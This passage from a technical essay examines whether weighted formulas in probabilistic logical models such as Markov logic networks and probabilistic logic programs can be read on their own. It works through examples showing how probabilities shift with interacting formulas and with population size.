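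If the formula has a weight of 1.2 instead, its consequences are no longer certain, and someone has to calculate their probabilities. Suppose Bob is friends with Anna and Chris, who are not friends with each other. If Anna smokes, Chris smokes with a probability of about 0.64. If Dana joins the group and is also friends with both Anna and Chris, the probability rises to about 0.77. Each result applies only to that group and its friendships. Proof still works for formulas the modeller has declared exact, such as a requirement that friendship be mutual.

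Even when formulas are exact, a system cannot always prove what follows from them. Delgrande and colleagues warn that many reasoning problems take too long to solve and that some have no algorithm that solves every case. Practical systems may therefore use a restricted language, or a procedure that misses some consequences or derives conclusions that do not follow.

Delgrande and colleagues also say that people can add, remove and correct statements without changing the inference procedure. This is true of weighted formulas too, but it only means that the software will still run. In the university experiment, adding automatically learned rules to the volunteers' formulas made the predictions less accurate. After adding or removing a formula, a modeller may also have to refit all the weights, including those of the unchanged formulas.

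### One weight for a million groundings

For 1,000 people, the smoking formula has 1,000,000 groundings but only one weight. If each grounding had its own weight, 1,000 of the weights would belong to trivial groundings and have no effect. The other 999,000 would be too many for anyone to read, and most pairs of people would provide too little data to estimate them.

The shared weight gives every friendship the same effect. If close friends have more influence than distant ones, the modeller needs another predicate and another formula, and each refinement makes the theory longer. Sharing parameters also doesn't make a model readable by itself. A convolutional neural network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, but researchers still have to find out what those weights detect.

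### Familiar names and different readers

Renaming Smokes as P17 and Friends as R4 would not change a model's probabilities. The names matter only to readers, who bring their own knowledge to them. This is useful when the knowledge fits the model, since a doctor who sees a formula about smoking can compare it with what she knows about patients. But most people take friendship to be mutual, which the smoking formula does not require. The data behind Friends may also record something else, such as who follows whom on a website. And when a neural network determines where a predicate holds, it may have learned a concept that does not match the predicate's name.

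Readers also differ in how much logic they know. A logician expects a person without friends to satisfy the smoking formula, but a doctor may not know the convention that makes this so. In his 2023 survey, Belle calls for a modelling framework that domain experts can understand, but in a 2017 paper he concedes that researchers know little about how a system's representation language relates to its human users.

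### Simulatable, decomposable or neither

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning method, for instance whether someone can prove that training reaches a unique solution.

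Lipton denies that rule-based systems and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. He thinks an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Later writers have largely accepted this. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) concedes that nobody could work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires a simulatable model to be decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well, which makes simulatability the most demanding of the three properties.

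Lipton also observes that a tree may have many nodes while each prediction follows one fairly short path. Probabilistic logical models often have the opposite problem, because someone can read the whole model in a few seconds but can't simulate it. The smoking formula fits on one line, but calculating Bob's probability directly from the definition means adding up the scores of all the worlds that agree with the evidence, and with even ten people there are far too many worlds to do this by hand. Efficient algorithms take shortcuts, but a person can't follow most of them by hand either.

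Logical models seem to do better on decomposability, because each predicate and each formula can be translated into English. Their weights are harder to interpret, because a weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example of a linear model that relates vaccination to flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The weight of a logical formula can change in the same way when a modeller adds a related formula. Logical models also have only partial algorithmic transparency. Learning the weights of a Markov logic network can't get stuck at a misleading local maximum, but the search for the formulas has no such guarantee.

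### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends inherently interpretable models for a different reason: they provide their own explanations. People usually explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent. If it were completely faithful to what the original computes, people could use it instead.

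Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. If people make mistakes on 1 percent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, a list of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests just as accurately.

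She also has evidence that people can correct a model when they can read it. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it led them to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models they found were sparse, using few features.

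This supports the idea that readable models are easier to correct, but the models were small and had no relations or quantifiers. Rudin argues for sparsity and meaningful features, not for logic itself, and she says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition because it depends on the domain. She cites the estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The volunteers in the computer science department wrote 96 formulas, more than ten times that number.

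Her point about faithfulness applies to logical models only when the software computes what the formulas imply, because only then do the formulas explain a prediction exactly. If the software uses sampling or another approximation, its answer may differ from what the formulas imply, and a reader can't tell by how much from the formulas alone.

### What relations and quantifiers add

Decision trees and Bayesian networks can be readable without relations or quantifiers, so a comparison with them helps to isolate what these contribute. Take the condition that Bob has at least one friend who smokes:

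∃y  Friends(y, Bob) ∧ Smokes(y)

Suppose there are ten other people, and a flat table has two columns for each, one for whether the person is Bob's friend and one for whether the person smokes. A decision tree can output "no" only after its tests have ruled out, for each person, either that they are a friend or that they smoke. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own endpoint in the tree, because an endpoint shared by two of them would also cover a case in which somebody is both a friend and a smoker. A Bayesian network could represent the condition as a node with 20 parents, but the node's full table would have 2²⁰ rows.

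| Representation | Size with ten other people | Effect of adding a person |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on the raw columns | at least 1,024 endpoints for "no" | minimum doubles |
| Full table in a Bayesian network | 1,048,576 rows | number of rows quadruples |
| Formula | one line | none |

The tree also clearly illustrates Lipton's distinction between size and path length, since it has more than a thousand endpoints but reaching any answer takes at most 20 tests.

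An analyst could reduce the tree to a single test by adding a column for "has a friend who smokes", and could replace a Bayesian network's full table with a shorthand for "at least one", but someone has to think of the column or the shorthand first. In first-order logic, a person or a learning algorithm can build the condition from the relations already in the data, and can replace Bob with a variable to state it for everyone. First-order logic also allows nested quantifiers, so "everyone has a friend who does not smoke" takes one line. Without them, the same sentence about 1,000 people would take 1,000 statements with 1,000 alternatives each, and someone would have to rewrite them all whenever a person joined.

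Belle describes graphical models as "essentially propositional", meaning that they deal with a fixed list of variables and cannot express statements about individuals in general. In his 2023 survey, he grants that a relational language over a finite set of individuals is only "syntactic sugar", a more convenient notation for a model that could be written without it. But he adds that the notation makes relations much simpler to specify and can sometimes speed up inference. For a fixed list of people, a large enough propositional model can therefore express any distribution that a Markov logic network can, but the Markov logic network has the advantage of using general statements that a person can write, read and dispute.

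In a Bayesian network, an expert can check the numbers one at a time. A radiologist, for example, can judge how often lung infiltrates show up on an X-ray without looking at the rest of the network. Moving to a Markov logic network adds general statements, but the expert may no longer be able to check each number separately.

### Reading a trained neural network

In a logical model, someone usually chooses the predicates before training, and inference uses the same formulas that people read. Researchers who study a neural network have to work out what its parts represent after it has been trained. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within 18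 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar turn at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method that describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary language. These descriptions may be easier to read than a formula, but Rudin's question about faithfulness applies to them because they are separate from the computation they describe.

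In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of its neuron units have one main job. If he is right, many parts of a network have a recognisable meaning even though nobody chose a vocabulary for them in advance. But a researcher who knows what each neuron detects still has to work out how the neurons act together, just as someone who understands every formula in a theory still has to work out what the theory implies about Bob.

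## Whether a weighted formula can be read by itself

A reader of the smoking formula and its weight of 1.2 wants to derive a claim about people, such as "Bob smokes with probability 0.77 if Anna does". A formula is readable in isolation if a claim of this kind, derived from the formula and its weight alone, is true in every model that contains them. Whether a formula meets this condition depends on the kind of claim. In Markov logic, each true grounding of a formula with weight w always multiplies a world's score by e^w. But turning scores into probabilities requires adding up the scores of all worlds, and that sum depends on every formula in the model.

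In *Induction of Interpretable Possibilistic Logic Theories from Relational Data*, Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2017) consider it crucial for interpretability that a formula can be read by itself. They find learned relational models "surprisingly hard to interpret" even though the models use logical formulas.

### When a weight is a log-odds

Richardson and Domingos suggest reading a weight as the log-odds between a world where the formula is true and a world where it is false, other things being equal. If Smokes(Bob) has a weight of 1.2 and appears in no other formula, the log-odds that Bob smokes are 1.2, which is a probability of 0.77.

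An if-then formula needs more care, even when it is the only formula in the model. For one individual, three of the four possible worlds satisfy "if R then S", so if the formula has weight w, the odds that it is true are 3e^w, not e^w. A weight of 1.2 gives the formula a probability of 0.91, and a weight of 0 still gives it 0.75. However, w does equal the log-odds of S given R.

These readings fail when formulas share atoms, because it may then be impossible to change the truth of one formula and keep the others fixed. The following example is adapted from Thimm's *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks*. Suppose Smokes(x) has a weight of 2 for everyone, and Smokes(Anna) has an additional weight of −5. Read alone, the first formula gives Anna a probability of 0.881 and the second gives her 0.0067. The model adds the weights to get −3, so the actual probability is 0.047. The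 condition "other things being equal" cannot be met here, because the two formulas are either both true of Anna or both false in every world.

Groundings of a single formula can share atoms too. If Anna, Bob and Chris are all friends with one another and the smoking formula has weight 1.2, Bob smokes with probability 0.857 when Anna does, up from 0.769 with Anna and Bob alone. This is one way domain size can change what a weight means.

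### Students and professors

Kuželka and colleagues show how misleading the weights can be in practice, with three formulas from a Markov logic network learned from the university department data (UW-CSE):

- −5.11: x is a student
- 5.11: x is a professor
- −12.01: x is not a student, or x is a professor, or x belongs to one of three other faculty types (faculty, adjunct or affiliate)

The first two formulas each contain a single predicate. Richardson and Domingos recommend adding such formulas because their weights can roughly capture how common each property is, leaving the other formulas to express dependencies. On their own, these two formulas give a person a 0.006 probability of being a student and a 0.994 probability of being a professor.

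The third formula reverses this order for anyone outside the three other faculty types. Its weight is negative, so it penalises every world in which it is true. It is true of professors and of anyone who isn't a student, so only a student who isn't a professor avoids the penalty.

| The person is | Weights that apply | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a student only | −5.11 | −5.11 | 0.855 |
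| a professor only | 5.11 − 12.01 | −6.90 | 0.143 |
| both | −5.11 + 5.11 − 12.01 | −12.01 | 0.001 |
| neither | −12.01 | −12.01 | 0.001 |

Being only a student is about six times (e^1.79) as likely as being only a professor. With the first two weights alone, it would be about 27,000 times less likely.

The comparison also depends on the evidence. For someone known to be an adjunct, the third formula is true whatever else holds, so its penalty cancels out and the probability of being a professor returns to 0.994. If nothing is known about the three faculty types, these formulas give a probability of 0.57 that the person is a professor and 0.43 that the person is a student. Other formulas in the full network could change all these figures.

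Part of the difficulty is the notation. Richardson and Domingos point out that one can negate a formula and reverse the sign of its weight. The third formula then becomes "x is a student and has none of the four faculty roles", with a weight of 12.01. This is much easier to understand and makes the conflict with the first formula visible. But a reader still has to find the conflict and add the weights, and a learned network may contain many such interactions.

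### Measuring how far the weights mislead

Thimm proposes detecting the problem by comparing the actual probability of each grounding of each formula with the probability it would have if that formula were the only one in the model. The coherence of the network is 1 minus an aggregate of the differences. If the aggregate is the largest difference, a coherence of 1 means that every grounding has the probability it would have if its formula were alone. The network with weights of 2 and −5 has a coherence of about 0.17, because Anna's probability is 0.047 but would be 0.881 with the general formula alone. The three university formulas, applied to one person about whom nothing is known, have a coherence of about 0.43.

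Coherence also distinguishes contradiction from ignorance. If a statement and its negation both have a weight of 10, the statement's probability is 0.5, the same as in a network with no formulas. But the contradictory network has a coherence of 0.5, while the empty one has a coherence of 1.

Thimm also uses the measure to predict problems when experts merge their networks. Suppose one expert writes that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not, with a weight of 1.85 for each rule. When another expert adds that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, the coherence falls from 0.98 to 0.55. Judging by its weight, each rule should hold with probability 0.95, but the two rules conflict for Nixon and have equal weights, so each holds for him with probability 0.5.

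A modeller can use coherence to check whether the weights reliably indicate the probabilities, but not to interpret a misleading weight. Because coherence is a single number for the whole network, it also doesn't identify the formulas that interfere with one another. Thimm proves that every distribution has a perfectly coherent network, but its formulas may not be the ones the modeller wrote. Calculating the measure also takes a lot of computation, since it requires inference for every grounding of every formula.

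### Writing probabilities instead of weights

Another remedy is to let people write probabilities and have software find the weights. Fisseler (2008), in *Toward Markov Logic with Conditional Probabilities*, illustrates the need for this with three statements about colds. The probability of having a cold is 0.01 for a person in general, 0.1 for a susceptible person, and 0.6 for someone who has been in contact with a person who has a cold.

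Fisseler first writes these rules as ordinary Markov logic formulas and uses the logarithm of each rule's probability as its weight. He reports that, with two people, the probability of a cold is 0.066 instead of 0.01, and the probability after contact with a sick person is 0.032 instead of 0.6. Entering the second rule backwards, as "anyone with a cold is susceptible", gives exactly these values. The rules as he prints them give 0.0024 and 0.0011, which also miss the intended values. Using log-odds as weights would not fix this, since it raises the last figure only to 0.003.

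Shared atoms are one cause of the mismatch. The other is the convention that an if-then formula is true whenever its if-part is false. If "susceptible people have colds" is true of only 10 percent of people under this convention, then the other 90 percent are susceptible and do not have colds. Fisseler built a dataset of 100 people that fits this description and learned weights from it for the first two statements. The learned model gave a susceptible person a 0.011 probability of having a cold. When he used data in which one of ten susceptible people had a cold, the probability was 0.0997, close to the intended 0.1.

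His solution replaces each weighted formula with a constraint on a conditional probability. For example, "(Cold(x) | Susceptible(x)) [0.1]" requires that each person, if susceptible, has a cold with probability 0.1. Many distributions may satisfy a set of constraints, so the software chooses the one with maximum entropy, which is roughly the one that adds the least information beyond the constraints. The result is still a Markov network with numerical parameters, but people read the constraints instead of the parameters.

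This makes each statement fully readable by itself, because a constraint holds in every model that contains it. But adding a constraint may leave no distribution that satisfies them all, and then there is no model. To work out the probability of anything the constraints don't mention, a reader still has to consider all of them together.

### Weights fitted to expert opinion

An expert's probabilities often contradict each other. *Combining Subjective Probabilities and Data in Training Markov Logic Networks* (Pápai, Ghosh and Kautz) gives the example of an expert who assigns P a probability of 0.5 but "P or Q" only 0.4, although "P or Q" can't be less probable than P. The paper's method looks for weights that bring the formulas' probabilities as close as possible to the expert's figures, and it can use training data at the same time. The modeller can state how confident the expert is in each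 figure, and as the data accumulate, they gradually outweigh the expert's figures.

Pápai and colleagues also show why a modeller can't simply set a formula's weight to the log-odds of the expert's probability. Suppose an expert correctly gives p a probability of 0.01, and the modeller fixes its weight to match. The model also contains ten formulas, "p or q₁" to "p or q₁₀", whose weights are learned from data. All ten are true when p is true, but when p is false, each is true only if its own q is. Each formula with weight w therefore multiplies the odds of p by 2e^w / (e^w + 1), which approaches 2 as w grows. If all ten weights are large, together they multiply the odds by almost 1,024 and raise the probability of p from 0.01 to about 0.91, even though the weight of p stays fixed.

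They tested the difference on a model of smoking and cancer among eight people. An expert supplied probabilities for five formulas, and the learner then fitted two more, about friends and relatives. With log-probabilities as the preferred weights for the expert's formulas, the probabilities of those five formulas moved by a total of 0.26 to 0.52 in three experiments, compared with less than 0.05 with the new method. In a simulation of an aircraft system that supplies fresh air to the cabin and keeps it pressurised, even inaccurate expert figures improved the learned model when there were few training examples, but the advantage had largely disappeared by about 500 examples.

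The method lets experts contribute in terms they understand, but the learned model still consists of weights. Someone who sees only the finished network can't recover the expert's figures from the weights one by one. If the expert's figures conflict with each other or with the data, the model won't match them exactly, so they no longer describe it reliably.

### What a rule guarantees in a probabilistic logic program

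Probabilistic logic programs put probabilities on their rules from the start. In a program without negation or cycles, Kuželka and colleagues explain, the rule

```
0.5::a :- b.
```

means that if b is true, then a is true with at least 50 percent probability. It is "at least" because a may have other causes. If the program also contains the fact `0.4::a`, the probability of a given b is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Only when no two rules for a can apply at once are their probabilities exactly the conditional probabilities, as Buchman and Poole (2017), in *Negative probabilities in probabilistic logic programs*, point out.

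Kuželka and colleagues warn that negation and cycles often produce programs whose rules people can't understand in isolation. The lower bound still holds with negation and cycles, provided that the program has exactly one model for every choice of active rules. Activating the rule can't then change b from true to false. If it did, the rule would have no effect in the new model, so that model would also be a model of the program without the rule. But that program has only one model, and b is true in it. Learning that b is true therefore never makes it less likely that the rule is active, and whenever the rule is active and b is true, a is true.

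But readers usually want more than a lower bound, and other natural readings do fail. Buchman and Poole give an example with a cycle, in which a can cause b and b can cause a:

```
1/3::a.    1/4::a :- b.
1/3::b.    1/4::b :- a.
```

In this program, the probability of a is 0.57 if b is true and 0.27 if b is false, whereas the two rules for a, read alone, give 1/2 and 1/3. The probabilities differ because a can cause b, so a is more likely when b is true and less likely when b is false. A reader therefore has to consider the rules for b as well to find the probability of a given b.

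Negation causes a different problem, because it lets a new rule lower the probability of an atom. This can't happen in a program without negation. If Bob is under stress with probability 0.38 and stress makes people smoke, he smokes with probability at least 0.38, whatever rules someone adds. Suppose instead that the rule is "people under stress smoke unless a doctor has warned them". With no rule about warnings, Bob still smokes with probability 0.38. Adding the fact that a doctor has warned him with probability 0.5 lowers this to 0.19, even though the new fact doesn't mention smoking.

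A program with negation inside a cycle may not define a probability distribution. Buchman and Poole describe nonconformists, who may start smoking because a friend does not smoke. If two nonconformists, Chris and Sam, are friends and have no other reason to smoke, the active rules allow one world where only Chris smokes and another where only Sam does. The program does not specify how to divide probability between these worlds.

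### Negative and complex "probabilities"

Modellers can't simply avoid negation, because without it some ordinary dependencies are out of reach. In an acyclic program without negation, a true cause can only raise the probability of its effect. Such a program can't make b likely (0.7) when a is false and unlikely (0.3) when a is true. Buchman and Poole's solution is to allow negative rule probabilities:

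```
0.5::a.    0.7::b.    -4/3::b :- a.
```

The usual calculation for combining two rules gives the probability of b given a as 1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 + 4/3) = 0.3, as required. The distribution over a and b is ordinary, although −4/3 is not a probability. The third rule makes sense only together with the second, because without `0.7::b` it would give b a probability of −4/3 when a is true. Buchman and Poole accept this consequence and recommend treating the numbers as "meaningless parameters".

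They do offer a more intuitive scale, on which a rule with probability p has the strength −ln(1 − p). When several rules apply, their strengths add, and a negative strength reduces support for the conclusion. Here 1.20 from the second rule and −0.85 from the third make 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. This scale makes the rules easier to combine but brings them closer to Markov logic, where each number is one contribution to a sum and a reader needs the others to get a probability.

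Some distributions cannot be represented even when parameters may be negative. In Buchman and Poole, *Why Rules are Complex*, the rules concern one property of four people and may not mention anyone by name. Suppose that exactly one of the four is on duty with probability 68/81, shared equally among them, that nobody is on duty with probability 1/81, and that every pair has some chance of being on duty together. To match these figures, a negative number times the square of a real number would have to be positive, so no program with real-valued parameters can represent the distribution, or even approximate it to arbitrary accuracy. With complex parameters, programs can represent almost every distribution for a fixed set of people. But Buchman and Poole leave open what a complex probability means, so the individual rules can no longer be read by themselves.

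### Asking the model instead of reading it

One can reply that nobody needs to read formulas one at a time, because a model can answer questions. Richardson and Domingos define the probability of any formula given any other, so a user can ask how likely a person outside the faculty is to be a student. The answer, 0.856, depends on all three university formulas and corrects the impression left by the first two. A user can also ask questions that most classifiers can't answer, such as whether everyone has a friend who smokes. For someone who has a definite question and trusts the inference software, an answer may be more useful than a readable formula.

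However, exact answers are often impractical to compute because the calculation is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Richardson and Domingos's own algorithm handles only questions and evidence about ground atoms, and estimates the answers by sampling. Alchemy, a widely used program for Markov logic, could give probabilities only for ground atoms, so Thimm added a new atom and a hard formula making it equivalent to the formula he wanted to ask about. In theory this doesn't affect the probabilities of other formulas, but he found that Alchemy's internal optimisations could alter them.

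Users also have to know what to ask. Kuželka and colleagues want models for exploring data, where people read formulas to find patterns nobody had thought to ask about. Queries can also reveal a wrong answer without showing which weight to change. Suppose an expert thinks that someone outside the faculty types should be equally likely to be only a student or only a professor. Either raising the professor weight from 5.11 to 6.90 or changing the third weight from −12.01 to −10.22 would achieve this. For an adjunct, the first change raises the probability of being a professor from 0.994 to 0.999, while the second doesn't affect it. Scores that measure each formula's influence on a particular answer can narrow the search, but the expert also has to work out how the two changes affect other people to choose between them.

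## Whether a formula keeps its meaning when the number of individuals changes

The sum that turns scores into probabilities runs over all possible worlds, so it depends on the number of individuals as well as the formulas. A modeller might train a Markov logic network on a department of 100 people and then apply it to a university of 10,000. The formulas and weights stay the same, but the probabilities may change, even for people who were in the original department.

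### More individuals, same weights

*Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with the formula P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x). Suppose P(x, y) means that x has written to y, Q(x) means that x is sociable, and nobody has recorded who wrote to whom. We find the probability that Anna is sociable in a population of n people by comparing the total score of the worlds where she is sociable with the total score of the worlds where she isn't.

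- If Anna is sociable, all n groundings about her are true, whether or not she has written to each person. Each person contributes a factor of e^w + e^w = 2e^w.
- If Anna is not sociable, a grounding is true only if she has not written to the person in question. Each person contributes a factor of e^w + 1.

Everything else cancels out, so the odds that Anna is sociable are

(2e^w / (1 + e^w))^n

With a weight of 1, each additional person multiplies the odds that Anna is sociable by 1.46. The probability is 0.594 for n = 1 and 0.978 for n = 10, and for n = 100 it differs from 1 by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. It rises even though there is no new evidence about Anna. Any positive weight makes the probability approach 1 as n grows, and even a weight of 0.1 gives 0.992 for n = 100. With a negative weight, the probability tends to 0. In a large population, the sign of the weight therefore determines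 whether the probability is close to 0 or 1, while its size only affects how quickly the probability approaches that limit as n grows.

Recording the relation removes this effect. If we know that Anna has written to exactly k people, the odds are e^(wk), however many other people there are. But k may grow with the population. Suppose the smoking formula has a weight of 1.2, all of Bob's friendships are mutual, and we know which of his friends smoke. Each friend who smokes adds 1.2 to the log-odds that Bob smokes, and each friend who doesn't subtracts 1.2. If 6 of his 10 friends smoke, the log-odds are 2.4 and Bob smokes with probability 0.917. If 60 of his 100 friends smoke, the log-odds are 24 and the probability is practically 1, although the proportion of smokers is the same.

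When the friendships are unknown, strangers matter too. The following probabilities come from the smoking formula alone, again with a weight of 1.2.

| People | Bob smokes, given that Anna does | Everybody smokes or nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 0.441 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

For 20 people whose friendships nobody has recorded, the formula means they almost certainly all have the same habit. A reader would probably take it to mean only that friends have a moderate tendency to be alike.

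### Models that ignore strangers

Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, find this kind of behaviour counter-intuitive. If Facebook gains 1,000 users in an hour, they argue, predictions about the 100 members of a particular group shouldn't change unless we know something specific about the new users. They call a model projective if it meets this requirement exactly. For any m smaller than n, if we take a projective model's distribution for n individuals and add up the probabilities of all worlds that agree about the first m, we get the model's distribution for m individuals alone. Their definition also requires that the individuals' names make no difference.

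A model in which any two people are friends with probability 0.1, independently of everyone else, is projective. If the probability is instead 5/n, where n is the number of people in the town, the model is not projective, although it may be more realistic, since it gives each person about five friends in a town of any size. It still has a weaker property, which Jaeger and Schulte call structural projectivity, because changing the parameter gives the right distribution for part of the town. For 100 people from a town of 1,000, the friendship probability is 5/1,000, which equals 0.5/100, so the parameter changes from 5 to 0.5.

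Markov logic networks in general lack even the weaker property. Jaeger and Schulte's counterexample uses a formula of the form "x smokes and x is a friend of y". Suppose we know that Anna and Bob are not friends with each other and that neither is a friend of themselves. In a model with only these two people, the formula is false whether or not Anna smokes, so she smokes with probability 0.5, whatever the weight. With a weight of 1, adding one more person raises this to 0.65, and adding ten raises it to 0.998, so changing the two-person model's weight cannot make it match these larger models.

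Jaeger and Schulte identify restrictions that guarantee projectivity. In Markov logic, it is enough that all the atoms in a formula contain the same variables. A formula about whether friendship is mutual meets this condition, because Friends(x, y) and Friends(y, x) both contain x and y, but the smoking formula does not. The restriction is severe because it makes a person's smoking independent of that person's friendships with others. The model can't represent friends influencing each other, or even smokers tending to choose other smokers as friends.

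A ProbLog program is projective if every variable in a rule's if-part also appears in its conclusion. This allows more, because a rule can make friendship between x and y depend on whether they both smoke. But it excludes the rule that x smokes if some y smokes and influences x, since y is missing from the conclusion. Under that rule, if anyone can influence anyone else, Bob's probability of smoking rises from 0.50 to 0.63 when a third person joins him and Anna, using the earlier probabilities of 0.38 for stress and 0.509 for influence. Relational Bayesian networks, the directed models that Jaeger and Schulte consider, need a similar restriction that prevents an atom's probability from combining the influences of an open-ended number of other individuals. *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (2021) describes the known projective fragments as "very restrictive".

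The restrictions do bring practical benefits. To answer a question about three people, the software needs to ground a projective model only for those three. Researchers can also learn from part of a network without modelling the rest, if they sample the individuals at random rather than, for instance, by following links from one person to the next. Even then, the learned parameter values may depend on the sample's size. Jaeger and Schulte give an example of a projective model that uses one parameter for both the probability that an individual has a property and the probability that two individuals are related. If half of 100 individuals have the property and none are related, the best estimate from the whole population is 1/202, but the best estimate from random pairs is 1/6. Using a separate parameter for each probability solves the problem.

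### What happens in very large populations

A weaker requirement than projectivity is that probabilities converge as the population grows, so that a result for 10,000 people is approximately right for 100,000. In *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025, revised October 2026), Koponen proves that this happens in the simplest case, where the model has a single predicate, which stands for a property, and its formulas contain no quantifiers. In a large population, the proportion of individuals with the property is then almost certain to be close to one of finitely many values. These values depend on the weights and are the points where a certain polynomial reaches its maximum.

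In one of Koponen's examples, the property could be whether a person is on duty. Pairs in which exactly one person is on duty have a weight of 2, and pairs in which neither is have a weight of 1. If α is the proportion of people on duty, the polynomial is 4α(1 − α) + (1 − α)², which is largest at α = 1/3. With Koponen's scores, which use powers of 2 instead of e, the probability that exactly two of six people are on duty is 0.82. In a large population, the proportion on duty is almost certainly close to a third. The weights therefore still influence the limit, but not as log-odds. Doubling both would leave the limit at a third, because the limit depends only on their ratio.

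Adding a relation makes the behaviour much less predictable. *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) analyses models with one property and one relation, whose formulas each link two individuals. The smoking formula belongs to this class. The paper's theorems imply that with any positive weight, whether 0.01 or 10, the probability that everybody smokes and the probability that nobody smokes both tend to 1/2 as the number of individuals grows.

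This balance is delicate. Suppose a modeller adds the formula Smokes(x) with a weight of 0.01, which by itself gives a person a 0.5025 probability of smoking. Among 1,000 people, it makes the world where everybody smokes about 22,000 times as probable as the one where nobody does, given the same friendships. Tousinejad and Koponen prove a more general result about small changes. They distinguish three kinds of model:

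- The probability of every first-order statement tends to 0 or 1.
- All the probabilities converge, but some of them to other values.
- The probability of at least one statement never settles.

For any margin, however small, there is a set of formulas for which changing the weights by less than that margin can turn a model of any of the three kinds into either of the other two. Weights learned from data always contain some error, so a modeller may not know which kind describes the population, even though a simple procedure can determine the kind from given weights for this class of models.

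Koponen also shows that a large weight doesn't guarantee that a rule will hold without exception. Her example is the rule that nobody has more than k friends, where k is any fixed number of at least 1. As Richardson and Domingos had already shown, the probability that the rule holds for everyone in a fixed population tends to 1 as the weight grows. But for any fixed weight, this probability tends to 0 as the population grows.

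The proof compares worlds that satisfy the rule with worlds that almost do. In any world where nobody has too many friends, one can choose a person and give them k + 2 friends. This breaks the rule in only a limited number of groundings, so it reduces the world's score by at most a constant factor. But there are n people to choose from, and each choice produces a different world. Only a bounded number of starting worlds can lead to the same result. The worlds with exceptions therefore have a higher total score than the worlds without them once n is large enough.

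A weight that makes the rule almost certain to hold among 50 people may not do so among a million. The rule can still describe a strong tendency. Another of Koponen's theorems implies that in a large population, probably at most n²/w of the rule's n^(k+2) groundings are false, a share that tends to 0 as the population grows. By contrast, the probability that the smoking formula holds without exception tends to 1 for any positive weight, because the formula is true whenever everybody has the same habit. So the weight alone doesn't determine whether a formula will hold for everyone in a large population.

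### Dividing the weight by the number of connections

Mittal and colleagues propose weakening each grounding as the population grows. Their domain-aware networks count the groundings that each atom in a formula can occur in, and divide the formula's weight by the largest count. In P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x), P(Anna, Bob) occurs in one grounding and Q(Anna) occurs in n, so the weight is divided by n. For a weight of 1, this gives the following probabilities that Anna is sociable.

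| n | Ordinary network | Domain-aware network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.620 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.622 |

As n grows, the log-odds in the domain-aware network approach half the weight, so the weight has a stable meaning again, at least for this question.

Mittal and colleagues tested the method on artificial data about friends, smoking and cancer. They trained on populations of 20 to 100 people and tested on populations of 50 to 1,000, with all friendships and half of the smoking habits given. They compared domain-aware networks with ordinary ones and with adaptive Markov logic networks, an earlier method by Jain, Barthels and Beetz that learns from several databases how weights should vary with population size. All three were equally accurate in small populations. In larger ones, accuracy dropped drastically for the ordinary and adaptive networks, and much less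 for the domain-aware networks.

The data suited the method, because people in larger populations had more friends. The simulation divided n people into about √n groups and made two people friends with probability 0.8 within a group and 0.1 across groups. This gave each person about 16 friends in a population of 100 and about 121 in a population of 1,000. If everyone had 16 friends in both populations, dividing by population size would make each friend's influence ten times weaker in the larger one, even though people had no more friends there. A weight of 120 in a domain-aware network acts like an ordinary weight of 1.2 among 100 people but like 0.12 among 1,000, so a reader has to know the population size to tell how much one friend matters.

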